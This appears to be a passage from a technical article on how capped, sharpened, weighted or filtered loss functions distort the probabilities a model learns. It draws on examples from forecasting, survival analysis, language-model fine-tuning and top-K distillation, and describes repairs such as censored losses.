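Language model users know this transformation as lowering the temperature. Sampling at temperature t means raising the model's probabilities to the power 1/t and rescaling them to sum to 1, so the report that scores best is the true distribution at temperature 1 − a. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that temperatures below 1 make a model's output less varied but raise its log loss, as one would expect if the original probabilities were roughly right.

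### The linear loss and beyond

At a = 1, the expected loss is 1 − Σ p(x) q(x), which is lowest when q gives the most likely item a probability of 1. This is the weather forecaster Skylar's payment scheme, written as a loss. If several items tie for most likely, dividing the probability among them in any way is equally good.

The formula still defines a loss when a is above 1, and researchers have trained language models with a = 10. Certainty in the most likely item still gives the lowest expected loss, but certainty in any other item that can occur is now a local minimum, so training can end at certainty in the wrong item. Suppose two items have true probabilities of 60% and 40%, and a model initially gives them 45% and 55%. Gradient descent on the linear loss moves the model towards certainty in the first item. With a = 10, it moves the model towards certainty in the second, because the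 model initially gave that item the higher probability.

### How this differs from a cap

If the true distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), it remains the best report when the log loss is capped at 4.605. Under generalised cross-entropy with a = 0.7, the best report is 0.308 away from it in total variation. That report ranks the items in the same order, but an item twice as likely as another gets about ten times its probability. A cap preserves the ratios among the items that still get some probability.

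Equally likely items show the reverse: generalised cross-entropy leaves their distribution unchanged, however many there are, while a cap can drop most of them.

In the earlier example of 50,000 items that follow Zipf's law, the top item's true probability is 8.8%. The distribution that scores best under a cap with a floor of 0.001 gives that item 20.4%, and the one that scores best under generalised cross-entropy with a = 0.7 gives it 87%.

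The probabilities in the best report stay above zero, but they can be far too small. For the machine with 600 kinds of fault, the best report with a = 0.7 gives a total fault probability of about two in 100 million, when the true probability is 30%.

Under a cap, a model that starts at the true distribution may stay there. Under generalised cross-entropy, training will move even a perfectly accurate model away from it, because shifting a little probability from a less likely item to a more likely one lowers the expected loss. In the example, moving one percentage point from the second item to the first lowers the expected loss by about 0.003.

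### Recovering the truth afterwards

If a is below 1 and the report is exactly the minimiser, anyone who knows a can undo the sharpening by raising each reported probability to the power 1 − a and rescaling. For example, doing this to the unrounded values of (0.908, 0.090, 0.002) returns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). At a = 1 recovery is impossible, because (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) lead to the same report.

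In practice, a trained model is rarely close enough to the minimiser to recover the probabilities of unlikely items accurately. Those probabilities depend on very small reported ones, and errors in the reported ones barely raise the expected loss. Suppose training stops with the third item at 1% instead of 0.23%, and the other two in the right proportion. The expected loss is only 0.0011 above its minimum, but the recovered probability is 14.7% instead of 10%. Under the log loss, reporting 14.7% directly would raise the expected loss by 0.0099, about nine times as much.

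Fine-tuned language models are an even harder case. They start from a pretrained model and often see the new data only once, so they may stop well short of the minimiser. In that case, the right exponent for undoing the change is unknown and probably differs from token to token.

Focal loss, −(1 − q(x))^γ ln q(x), raises the same problem, although it is unbounded and grows like the log loss as q(x) approaches 0. Its designers wanted a detector to concentrate on difficult objects, so the first factor shrinks the loss on examples the model already gets right. In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved that the minimiser keeps the items in order, but that the loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. With γ = 2, the best report for (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) is about (0.49, 0.35, 0.16), flatter than the truth. The minimiser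 always understates the most likely item's probability when it reports more than 50% for that item, but it can overstate that probability when the reported value is low. Charoenphakdee and colleagues also derived a formula that recovers the true probabilities from the minimiser. They suggest that focal loss sometimes makes neural networks' confidence more accurate in practice because its flattening offsets their usual overconfidence.

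### A correction that makes the loss proper

A better remedy is to correct the loss before training. Parry and colleagues' construction, which repaired the capped log loss, adds a term that depends on the whole report. Here it gives

−((1 + a)/a) · q(x)^a + Σ q(y)^(1+a).

To check that this is strictly proper, take the expected loss and look at the part that depends on one item's reported probability q, when its true probability is p:

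−((1 + a)/a) · p · q^a + q^(1+a).

The slope of each item's part is (1 + a) · q^(a−1) · (q − p). This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the part is lowest at q = p. The true distribution therefore minimises every part, and any other report makes at least one part larger.

Adding the constant 1/a to the corrected loss makes it zero when a report is certain of the right item, and doesn't change the minimiser. In the example with a = 0.7, the correction leaves the truth's expected loss at 0.616 but raises the sharpened report's from 0.546 to 0.793. The corrected loss is still bounded, with a maximum of 1 + 1/a.

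At a = 1, the formula without the constant is −2q(x) + Σ q(y)², which is the Brier loss minus 1. As a approaches 0, the formula with the constant approaches the log loss. The correction therefore gives a range of strictly proper losses between the log and Brier losses.

*Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) restores properness in another way. Classifiers usually convert their class scores to probabilities with a formula called softmax. The paper replaces softmax with a conversion matched to the value of a, which also makes the training problem convex in the scores, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The method produces a sharpened distribution for classifying and a second distribution, obtained by raising the first one's probabilities to the power 1 − a and rescaling them to sum to 1. The loss is proper for the second distribution.

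### Why people use these losses: wrong labels

Sharpening can be useful when some of the recorded answers are wrong. Suppose a picture certainly shows a cat, but 40% of the labels in a ten-class dataset have been randomly replaced with one of the other nine classes. The recorded label is then "cat" with probability 60% and each of the other classes with probability 4.4%. A model that minimises the log loss learns those probabilities. With generalised cross-entropy and a = 0.7, the best report gives "cat" a probability of 99.8%.

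For the linear loss, the protection is exact if the aim is to pick the right class. With c classes, the linear losses for all the possible labels always add up to c − 1. If a fraction η of labels changes at random to other classes, the expected loss becomes

(1 − ηc/(c − 1)) · (expected loss with correct labels) + a constant.

The multiplier is positive as long as η is below (c − 1)/c, or 90% for ten classes, so the same report remains best.

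However, the loss treats uncertainty about the picture itself the same way as uncertainty from wrong labels. If a blurry picture has a 60% chance of showing a cat and a 40% chance of showing a dog, the same labelling errors reduce the chances of the labels "cat" and "dog" to 37.8% and 26.7%. The best report with a = 0.7 is then 76% cat and 24% dog.

*Being Properly Improper* (2021) studies when an improper loss can undo a distortion exactly. It calls a loss "twist-proper" if, for any distortion of the true probabilities, some setting of the loss recovers them, but the right setting can vary between examples. If 20% of yes/no labels are reversed, a true probability of 90% becomes 74%, and recovering it requires a = 0.52. A true probability of 70% becomes 62%, which requires a = 0.42. The corrected, strictly proper loss rewards accurate probabilities for the recorded labels, so it doesn't remove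 the errors.

The linear loss gives the most protection but is hard to train with. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Zhang and Sabuncu reached at most 38.3% accuracy with it after 2,000 passes through the correctly labelled data, while the log loss reached 39.9% after seven. An untrained model assigns each class a probability of about 1%, and the linear loss then raises the right class's score only about a hundredth as strongly as the log loss. Values of a between 0 and 1 are a compromise between the two losses.

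Bondugula and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. They trained on data with and without 40% random label errors and chose *a* by its performance on held-out data.

| Dataset and loss | Accuracy, clean labels | Accuracy, 40% wrong | Calibration error, clean labels | Calibration error, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
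| CIFAR-10, log loss | 90.8% | 77.3% | 5.7% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, generalised cross-entropy | 90.6% | 83.8% | 6.1% | 13.0% |
| CIFAR-10, matched conversion | 91.0% | 83.5% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-100, log loss | 64.7% | 42.3% | 22.2% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-100, generalised cross-entropy | 64.8% | 51.4% | 22.9% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-100, matched conversion | 64.4% | 52.7% | 22.2% | 23.5% |

With wrong labels, generalised cross-entropy was more accurate than the log loss on both datasets. It was also better calibrated on CIFAR-10, but far worse calibrated on CIFAR-100. With clean labels the three methods were nearly equal, and all had large calibration errors on CIFAR-100. Real networks therefore have other errors that can outweigh the difference between the minimisers.

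### Fine-tuning language models

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to reproduce example answers one token at a time, usually with the log loss. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proposed multiplying each token's log loss by the model's own probability for that token. Their program treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient.

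Multiplying the log loss −ln q by q, with the multiplier held constant, gives exactly the gradient of the linear loss 1 − q. The slope of −ln q is −1/q, and multiplying it by q gives −1, which is the slope of 1 − q. A multiplier of q^a instead gives −q^(a−1), the slope of generalised cross-entropy. The multiplier has to be held constant because the loss would otherwise be −q ln q, which rises with q when q is below 1/e, or about 37%. Training would then lower the right token's probability whenever it was below that threshold.

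In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared such losses across eight models, 27 benchmarks and seven subject areas. They write the linear loss as −p and the loss with a = 10 as −p^10, where p is the probability the model gives to the token in the example answer. They expected the best choice to depend on how much the model already knew. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the tokens of the example answers an average probability of about 0.8 in mathematics, 0.5 in medicine and almost zero in puzzles that require reading words drawn in keyboard characters. The next table shows some of their scores, in percent.

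| Task | Model | Before fine-tuning | Log loss | Linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Coding | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 63.6 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Low-resource languages | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| Word puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

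The linear loss did better in mathematics and coding, roughly as well in medicine, and worse on the languages and puzzles. When Li and colleagues varied a on the mathematics tasks, accuracy rose until a was about 1 and then stayed level up to 10. On the puzzles, the best value was 0.1, the smallest they tried. In general instruction-following, the linear loss did better with larger models. Judges preferred the answers of the model trained with it 41% of the time at 3 billion parameters, 50% at 7 billion and 57% at 14 billion.

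The gradients explain much of this pattern. Each loss pushes up the right token's score by q^a · (1 − q), where q is the token's current probability. If q is 1%, the push is 0.99 under the log loss (a = 0), 0.0099 under the linear loss (a = 1) and about 10⁻²⁰ with a = 10. A model that knows nothing about the puzzles therefore gets almost no correction from the linear loss or the loss with a = 10. If q is 80%, the log and linear losses push almost equally hard, at 0.20 and 0.16. The main difference is then that the linear loss gives little weight to unlikely tokens, which in a long worked solution may be mistakes or arbitrary choices of wording. Skipping every token below 20% and keeping the log loss for the rest gave similar gains in mathematics.

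Li and colleagues also tested the effect of label errors directly, on a set of science questions called OpenBookQA. With correct labels, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 95.0% after training with the log loss and 93.4% with the linear loss. After they added a small amount of label noise, it scored 27.0% with the log loss and 91.6% with the linear loss. If the errors were random, the minimisers alone can't explain the log loss's drop, because the right answer would still be the most likely label, and the distribution that minimises the log loss would still give it the highest probability. The drop probably came from how the model learned from the unexpected labels.

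Part of the advantage in mathematics may come from how the answers were generated. Li and colleagues generated mathematical answers at temperature 1, which sometimes selects unlikely tokens, but answers for medicine and puzzles at temperature 0, which always selects the most likely token. A sharpened model selects unlikely tokens less often at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature of a model trained with the log loss could give some of the same benefit, so a fair comparison would tune the temperature separately for each loss.

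Their theoretical analysis doesn't show whether the probabilities are accurate either. It measures success by the chance that a token sampled from the model matches the true token, which is 1 minus the expected linear loss. A model that always gives the most likely token a probability of 1 scores better on this measure than one that gives every token its true probability.

### The effect on variety

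A little sharpening at each token compounds over a long text. Suppose a text involves 20 successive choices, each with true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The chance of choosing the most likely option every time is about one in 27,000. With a = 0.5, the best-scoring report gives that option a probability of 78.3% at each choice, which raises the chance to about one in 135.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, measured the effect on stories written by a model with 1 billion parameters. Precision is the share of the model's stories that resemble human ones, and recall is the share of human stories that fall within the model's range. With the log loss, precision was 81.4% and recall was 8.9%. GOLD multiplies each token's log loss by the square root of the token's probability, which corresponds to a = 0.5. With GOLD, precision rose to 99.3%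 and recall fell to 0.2%, so nearly all the model's stories were plausible but they covered almost none of the variety in human stories.

The loss of variety is similar but less consistent in mathematics. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, fine-tuned two models and tested each on five benchmarks. When the model had one attempt at each problem, Wu and colleagues' method, which has the gradient of the linear loss, beat the log loss in all ten comparisons. When the model had 16 attempts and only one had to be right, the method did worse in six comparisons, better in three and tied in one. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 17.7% to 26.1% with one attempt, but lowered it from 50.0% to 40.1% with 16. The method also reduced the spread of the model's token probabilities more than any other method they measured.

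The same family can produce more variety if a is negative. The loss is then unbounded, and *On the alpha-loss Landscape in the Logistic Model* (2020) notes that it gives unlikely outcomes more weight than the log loss does. Verine and colleagues tried a = −0.4. With that setting, if the true distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the best report is the flatter (0.53, 0.32, 0.15). In the story-writing test, recall rose to 11.9% but precision fell to 54.2%.

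In theory, sampling from that flatter report at a temperature of 1/1.4, or 0.71, recovers the true distribution. Verine and colleagues found that lowering the temperature after such training could help. On a test of writing short Python programs, one model trained this way and sampled at temperature 0.8 had the same recall as the log-loss model at temperature 1, and higher precision (8.7% against 6.7%). Raising the temperature can't recover the true distribution from a model that has reached the linear loss's minimiser, because every token except the most likely one has a probability of zero.

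## What happens when only some outcomes are scored?

Capping, clipping and smoothing change how the loss depends on a reported probability. An evaluator can also keep a strictly proper loss but apply it only when certain outcomes occur, for instance by grading storm forecasts only on days when a storm struck. A forecaster then minimizes expected loss by shifting probability from unscored outcomes to scored ones.

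### The distribution that a filter rewards

Suppose the evaluator multiplies the log loss by a weight w(x) that depends on which outcome x occurred. The expected loss is then

−Σ w(x) p(x) ln q(x).

Let W be the sum of w(x)p(x) over all outcomes, and let r(x) = w(x)p(x)/W. The values of r add up to 1, so r is a probability distribution, and the expected loss equals

W × ( −Σ r(x) ln q(x) ).

The bracket is the ordinary expected log loss when outcomes are drawn from r. The log loss is strictly proper, so the only minimiser is q = r. The best report is therefore proportional to w(x)·p(x), and it equals p only if every outcome that can occur has the same weight.

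A yes-or-no filter gives some outcomes a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. Suppose the true probabilities are 50% for calm, 30% for a gale and 20% for a hurricane, and the evaluator ignores calm days. Multiplying by the weights gives 0%, 30% and 20%, and rescaling these to sum to 100% gives 0%, 60% and 40%. This is the true distribution conditional on passing the filter.

| Report (calm, gale, hurricane) | Loss if calm | Loss if gale | Loss if hurricane | Expected loss |
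|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | not scored | 1.204 | 1.609 | 0.683 |
| (0, 0.6, 0.4) | not scored | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.337 |

The false report has a lower loss than the truth on every scored day, so its total loss can never be higher. Using a bounded proper loss does not prevent this, because the derivation works for any strictly proper loss. Under the Brier loss, the same false report has an expected filtered loss of 0.240, compared with 0.430 for the truth. Filtering also leaves no safe range of probabilities, unlike a cap. Calm is the most likely outcome here, and the best report still gives it zero probability.

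Milder weights distort the report less. If the evaluator scores every day but triples the loss on hurricane days, the best report is (0.357, 0.214, 0.429). A reader who knows the weights can recover the forecaster's actual probabilities by dividing each reported probability by its weight and rescaling the results to sum to 1. But a reader can't tell from (0, 0.6, 0.4) whether the forecaster thought calm had a 5% or a 95% chance.

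The weight can also be the chance that an outcome passes the filter. Suppose the evaluator scores only days that lead to many insurance claims, as 90% of hurricanes, 10% of gales and no calm days do. The best-scoring report is then (0, 0.143, 0.857). The same formula applies if someone filters a model's training targets this way.

### Filters that use only what was known beforehand

A filter is harmless if it depends only on information the forecaster had when making the report. If the evaluator scores only winter days, every possible outcome on a given winter day has the same weight, so the true distribution is still the best report, even if winter days are harder to forecast.

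*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 cases to compare scoring every outcome with scoring only the largest ones. Each outcome came from a normal distribution whose mean varied from case to case. One forecaster knew the mean and predicted it. An "extremist" also knew the mean but always added 2.5. Over all the cases, the mean absolute error was 0.64 for the first forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. On the cases where the outcome exceeded 1.64, about the largest 5%, the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

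These were single-number predictions, but the cause is the same. If people examine forecasts only after a disaster, forecasters do well by always predicting one. Lerch and colleagues point to the Italian scientists who stood trial for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. A court convicted six of them in 2012, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

Lerch and colleagues note that selecting cases by the value of the forecast, rather than by the outcome, avoids this bias against an accurate forecaster. But a forecaster who knows the selection rule may be able to exploit it by changing the report. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the scored region depends on the report. The loss is −ln q(x) if the outcome x falls in the central part of the reported distribution q, and a constant −ln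 α otherwise, where α is the probability that the report leaves outside the central part. Suppose the true distribution is normal with variance 1 and α is 50%. Reporting the true distribution gives an expected loss of 0.842, while reporting a normal distribution with half the variance gives 0.676. The narrower report has the lower expected loss whenever α is above about 5.2%.

### How economists found the problem

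Banks care more about large losses than about ordinary returns, and central banks care about whether inflation will stay near its target. In 2007, the economists Amisano and Giacomini proposed comparing forecasts by multiplying the log score by a weight that depends on the outcome. A risk manager could give returns below some threshold a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.

*Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* (Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk, 2008) showed that scoring only the outcomes in a chosen region favours whichever forecast puts more probability there. The paper compared a standard normal distribution with a Student-t distribution of the same variance, which has fatter tails. The Student-t density is higher at every value below about −2.5. If the evaluator scores only those values, the Student-t forecast always scores better, even when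 the normal distribution generated the data. In that case, the true probability of a value below −2.5 is 0.6%, but the Student-t forecast puts it at 1.2%.

Diks and colleagues also generated 10,000 series of 2,000 draws from the normal distribution. With a threshold of −2.5, the false Student-t forecast got a better weighted score than the true normal forecast in almost every series. Gneiting and Ranjan independently made the same objection in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (2011), writing that the weighted test "can be hedged."

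### Two repairs

Diks and colleagues proposed two replacements. Let A be the region of interest and q(A) the total probability that the report gives it.

The conditional loss is −ln( q(x)/q(A) ) if the outcome is in A, and zero otherwise. Dividing by q(A) removes the benefit of moving probability into A, so no report has a lower expected loss than the true distribution, though many false reports have the same one. In the storm example, the conditional loss is the same for the truth, for (0, 0.6, 0.4) and for (0.98, 0.012, 0.008), because all three make a gale 1.5 times as likely as a hurricane.

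*Localising Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, an earlier version of the work by de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2023), shows how serious such a tie can be. It compares two Laplace distributions, which are symmetric with a sharp peak, that have the same spread but are centred on −1 and 1. Their densities have the same shape below −2, so they get the same conditional loss there. Yet the distribution centred on −1 gives that region a probability of 18.4%, and the one centred on 1 gives it 2.5%. That difference matters a great deal to a bank deciding how much money to hold against losses.

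The censored loss keeps this information:

- If the outcome is in A, the loss is −ln q(x).
- If the outcome is outside A, the loss is −ln( 1 − q(A) ).

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that it lies in some range. Here the evaluator treats everything outside A as a single outcome, "elsewhere", to which the report gives probability 1 − q(A). The censored loss is the log loss for this shorter list of outcomes. It is therefore lowest on average only when the report gives every outcome in A its true probability, which also makes the probability of "elsewhere" correct.

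The simple filter fails because it leaves out the loss for outcomes outside region A, which rises as a forecaster moves probability into A. The censored loss equals the conditional loss plus a yes-or-no log loss for whether the outcome lands in A. Holzmann and Klar show in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) that adding a score for the region's probability also fixes the conditional versions of other losses.

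The censored loss doesn't depend on how a report divides probability outside the region. If the 50% chance of calm covered sun and fog, a forecaster could divide it between them in any way without changing the loss, and so would have no incentive either to misreport those two probabilities or to get them right.

An example from de Punder and colleagues shows how the choices differ. A vase holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue, and Jim wins a car if he draws the silver ball. Jim thinks the vase holds one silver, four orange and one blue. Pam thinks it holds two silver, one orange and three blue. Jim is exactly right about the chance of winning, while Pam is closer on the other colours.

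| Loss | Jim's expected loss | Pam's expected loss | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on all three colours | 1.330 | 1.127 | Pam |
| Log loss, scored only if silver | 0.299 | 0.183 | Pam |
| Conditional loss for silver | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Censored loss for silver | 0.451 | 0.521 | Jim |

Under the simple filter, Pam wins by overstating the chance of silver, and a forecaster who called silver certain would beat them both. The conditional loss is useless for a region with only one outcome, because that outcome always has a conditional probability of 1.

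The censored loss also works with weights between 0 and 1. Its formula becomes

−w(x) ln q(x) − (1 − w(x)) ln( 1 − Σ w(y) q(y) ).

Diks and colleagues explain this as a lottery in which the evaluator sees outcome x with probability w(x) and otherwise learns only that the outcome was hidden. The formula is the average loss over that lottery.

Gneiting and Ranjan repaired a different loss, the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier losses for every question of the form "will the outcome be at most z?" They attached the weights to the thresholds z, which the evaluator chooses beforehand, and scored every question whatever the outcome. The resulting loss is proper because it is a weighted sum of proper losses. But if the region is in the middle of the range, this loss also depends on how the report divides the remaining probability between the two sides. De Punder and colleagues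 constructed a case in which a forecast that was exactly right inside the region had a worse expected score than one that was wrong there.

### How well do the repairs tell forecasts apart?

Suppose one of two forecasts is exactly right within the region, and a test is used to determine which. De Punder and colleagues proved that, among all tests with a given rate of false alarms, the one based on the censored log loss is the most likely to detect when the second forecast is right. The test based on the conditional log loss lacks this property.

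They then compared the two approaches on real data, including daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from 1996 to 2022, American inflation and Dutch temperatures. They used censored and conditional versions of four losses, including the log and quadratic losses. In each application, they started with six forecasting methods and discarded those that a loss showed to be worse at 90% confidence. A loss that left fewer methods had separated them more decisively.

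The next table shows how often the censored version left strictly fewer methods than the conditional one, and the ratio of the conditional version's count to the censored version's. The last two columns repeat the comparison after adding a yes-or-no log loss to the conditional version. The individual rows use the shortest forecast horizon, and the averages cover all horizons and regions.

| Region of interest | Censored left fewer | Ratio | Censored left fewer, after correction | Ratio, after correction |
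|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large S&P 500 losses | 75% | 2.38 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Joint losses on two share funds | 33% | 1.20 | 17% | 0.98 |
| Inflation near 2% | 92% | 2.67 | 67% | 1.69 |
| Inflation far from 2% | 92% | 2.04 | 33% | 1.19 |
| High temperatures | 58% | 1.92 | 33% | 1.29 |
| Temperatures near 18°C | 58% | 2.21 | 42% | 1.42 |
| Average | 56% | 1.82 | 27% | 1.18 |

Most of the censored loss's advantage disappears once the conditional loss also scores the region's total probability. Nobody knows the true distribution of share returns or inflation, so these results measure only how clearly each loss separated the methods, and the wrong method could still have scored better. The simulations by Diks and colleagues are better evidence of whether the right one scores better, because the true distribution was known. Both repaired losses gave it a better average score than the false one, and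 the censored loss separated the two more clearly.

### Incomplete observations in survival analysis

Survival analysis predicts the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's failure. Many observations are incomplete because the patient leaves the study or the study ends before the event happens. Researchers know only that the event had not happened by that time. If they ignore the difference between complete and incomplete observations, a false distribution can score better than the true one.

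In *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues give a simple counterexample. Suppose survival times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one year. Patients also drop out, independently of their health, at times that follow the same distribution. The study records whichever comes first, so half the records are deaths and half are dropouts.

If the evaluator applies the ordinary log loss to every recorded time, as though each were a death, a forecast with rate μ has an expected loss of

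μ/2 − ln μ.

The true forecast, with μ = 1, has a loss of 0.5. The false forecast, with μ = 2, has the lowest possible loss, 0.307, because it matches the rate at which records end. That rate is twice the death rate because a record can end for two reasons. The false forecast gives a patient a 13.5% chance of surviving more than a year, when the true chance is 36.8%.

Leaving out the dropouts doesn't help. A death at time t enters the data only if the patient has not already dropped out, so the weight w(t) is the probability of that, e^(−t). Multiplying it by the true density, also e^(−t), gives e^(−2t), so the best-scoring forecast again has rate 2. It gives long survival times too little probability because they are missing from the data more often than short ones.

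The right-censored log loss fixes this. For a patient who dies, the loss is the usual −ln of the density reported for the time of death. For a patient who drops out, it is −ln of the reported probability of surviving beyond the dropout time. This is the same censored loss as before, with a region that ends when the patient drops out.

| Treatment of dropouts | Expected loss of the truth (rate 1) | Expected loss of the false forecast (rate 2) | Best rate |
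|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as deaths | 0.500 | 0.307 | 2 |
| Left out | 0.250 | 0.153 | 2 |
| Scored by the chance of surviving longer | 0.500 | 0.653 | 1 |

Zobolas and colleagues prove that the right-censored log loss is strictly proper if dropping out is independent of survival, the densities are positive, and every patient would eventually die or drop out. If patients leave because they are getting worse, the independence condition fails, and researchers usually can't detect this from the data.

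The last condition matters because an analysis can leave out patients who have neither event, all of whom are survivors. Zobolas and colleagues calculate the effect on the survival Brier score, a widely used loss that scores predictions of whether a patient survives past a chosen time and gives some records extra weight to make up for dropouts. Suppose 60% of patients survive past that time, half would still be in the study by then, and 10% would reach the end of the study without dying or dropping out. If the analysis leaves out that 10%, predicting a 50% chance of survival scores best. Scoring those patients as survivors at the end of the study would remove the error.

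Another problem arises when a model predicts probabilities for intervals, such as months, instead of exact times. If a patient drops out mid-month, the evaluator needs the chance that the patient would have died later that month, which the forecast doesn't include. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, shows that an interval version of the censored log loss is proper if the evaluator supplies the correct value for this chance. Nobody knows that value, so the practical remedy is to use short intervals, which leave less to guess.

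## What does a model learn when rare items or high-loss examples are removed?

Engineers sometimes leave outcomes out of a training loss to save storage or to keep bad data from affecting the model. Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the probabilities of a larger "teacher", is a good setting for measuring the effect. Researchers know the teacher's probabilities exactly, so they can treat them as the true distribution.

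At every position in the training text, the teacher gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing all these probabilities for a trillion tokens would take 128 petabytes with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 models. Engineers therefore often store only the K largest probabilities at each position.

### Keeping the K largest probabilities

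Suppose the teacher gives its three most likely tokens probabilities of 40%, 25% and 15%, and divides the other 20% among thousands of tokens. If K is 3, the loss covers only the first three. This is a filter that gives those tokens a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0, so the student minimizes its loss by predicting 50%, 31.25% and 18.75% for the three tokens and zero for everything else.

Anshumann and colleagues reach the same result through the gradient. Let t be the teacher's distribution, q the student's, and S the total probability that the teacher gives to the K stored tokens. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of token i, the score that softmax turns into a probability, is

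- S · q(i) − t(i) if the token is stored
- S · q(i) if it is not.

With the full distribution, S is 1 and the slope is q(i) − t(i), which is zero when the student matches the teacher. With K = 3, training would move a student away from the teacher even if the two already matched. The slope for the top token would be 0.8 × 0.40 − 0.40 = −0.08, and the slopes for the missing tokens would add up to 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16. Training moves each logit against its slope, so it would raise the top token's logit and lower those of the missing tokens. Rescaling the stored probabilities to add up to 1 beforehand doesn't help, because it only divides every slope by S.

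To measure the effect, Anshumann and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens, using a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The next table gives each student's log loss on text and its expected calibration error (ECE).

| Stored tokens | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training on the text) | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3.04 | 10.6% |
| 5 | 2.96 | 7.7% |
| 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
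| 25 | 2.82 | 3.2% |
| 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 2.77 | 1.1% |
| 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Full distribution | 2.75 | 0.7% |

With 25 or fewer stored tokens, the student predicted text worse than one without a teacher. The students were also overconfident, as the formula predicts. Small differences in the last column mean little, since a second table in the paper reports an ECE of 0.4% for the student without a teacher.

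The pattern was the same in a larger experiment, where a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters taught students with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The last two columns give the students' average scores on language-understanding tests before and after they were trained to follow instructions.

| Training | Log loss | ECE | Test score | Score after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
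| No teacher | 2.37 | 0.3% | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| 12 largest | 2.50 | 4.7% | 56.6 | 57.7 |
| 50 largest | 2.40 | 1.8% | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| 12 sampled at random | 2.35 | 0.2% | 57.5 | 59.4 |
| Full distribution | 2.34 | 0.2% | 57.5 | 58.4 |

The students that learned from the largest probabilities had a worse log loss than the student trained without a teacher, but better test scores. This is probably because such tests depend mostly on which answer the model ranks highest, and scaling up the stored probabilities doesn't change their order. Someone who looked only at test scores could therefore miss the damage to the probabilities.

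### Accounting for the missing probability

One repair adds an extra item, which Anshumann and colleagues call a ghost token, to hold all the probability outside the top K. In the example, the teacher's four probabilities are then 40%, 25%, 15% and 20%, and the loss compares them with the student's probabilities for the same four items. This is the censored loss again, with the top K tokens as the region of interest. The slope for each stored token becomes q(i) − t(i), exactly as with the full distribution. For every other token it is

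q(i) · (1 − m_t / m_q),

where m_t and m_q are the teacher's and student's total probabilities outside the top K. If the student's total is too high, training lowers all those tokens by the same rule, whatever the teacher thought of each. The student therefore learns how much probability to leave for rare tokens, but not how to divide it.

With 50 stored tokens, the extra item lowered the student's log loss from 2.80 to 2.77 and its ECE from 2.2% to 0.4%. Spreading the missing probability evenly over the vocabulary also brought the ECE to 0.4% but raised the log loss to 2.85, because real tokens are far from equally likely.

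Anshumann and colleagues also tried giving the missing probability to whichever token came next in the text. With 50 stored tokens, this gave a log loss of 2.76 and an ECE of 1.3%. The method still understates the probability of rare tokens. Suppose the teacher is accurate and leaves 20% of the probability outside the top K. The tokens outside the top K receive that 20% only when one of them comes next, which happens 20% of the time, so on average they receive 4% instead of 20%.

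Random sampling removes the distortion for every token. The program draws 50 tokens at random from the teacher's distribution and stores how often each one appeared, instead of storing the largest probabilities. This leaves about 12 different tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01% appears in only about one set of draws in 200, but the program then records it as 2%, so its recorded probability is correct on average. The slope q(i) − t(i) is linear in the teacher's probability t(i), so it is also correct on average.

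Anshumann and colleagues prove that, at any one position, keeping the K largest probabilities gives a smaller error than keeping any other K tokens. But that error always favours the same tokens, so it doesn't cancel out over many positions. They also measured the angle between the resulting training gradient and the one from the full distribution. It was 58 degrees with the 12 most probable tokens and 30 degrees with the 300 most probable, but 4 degrees with 12 sampled tokens.

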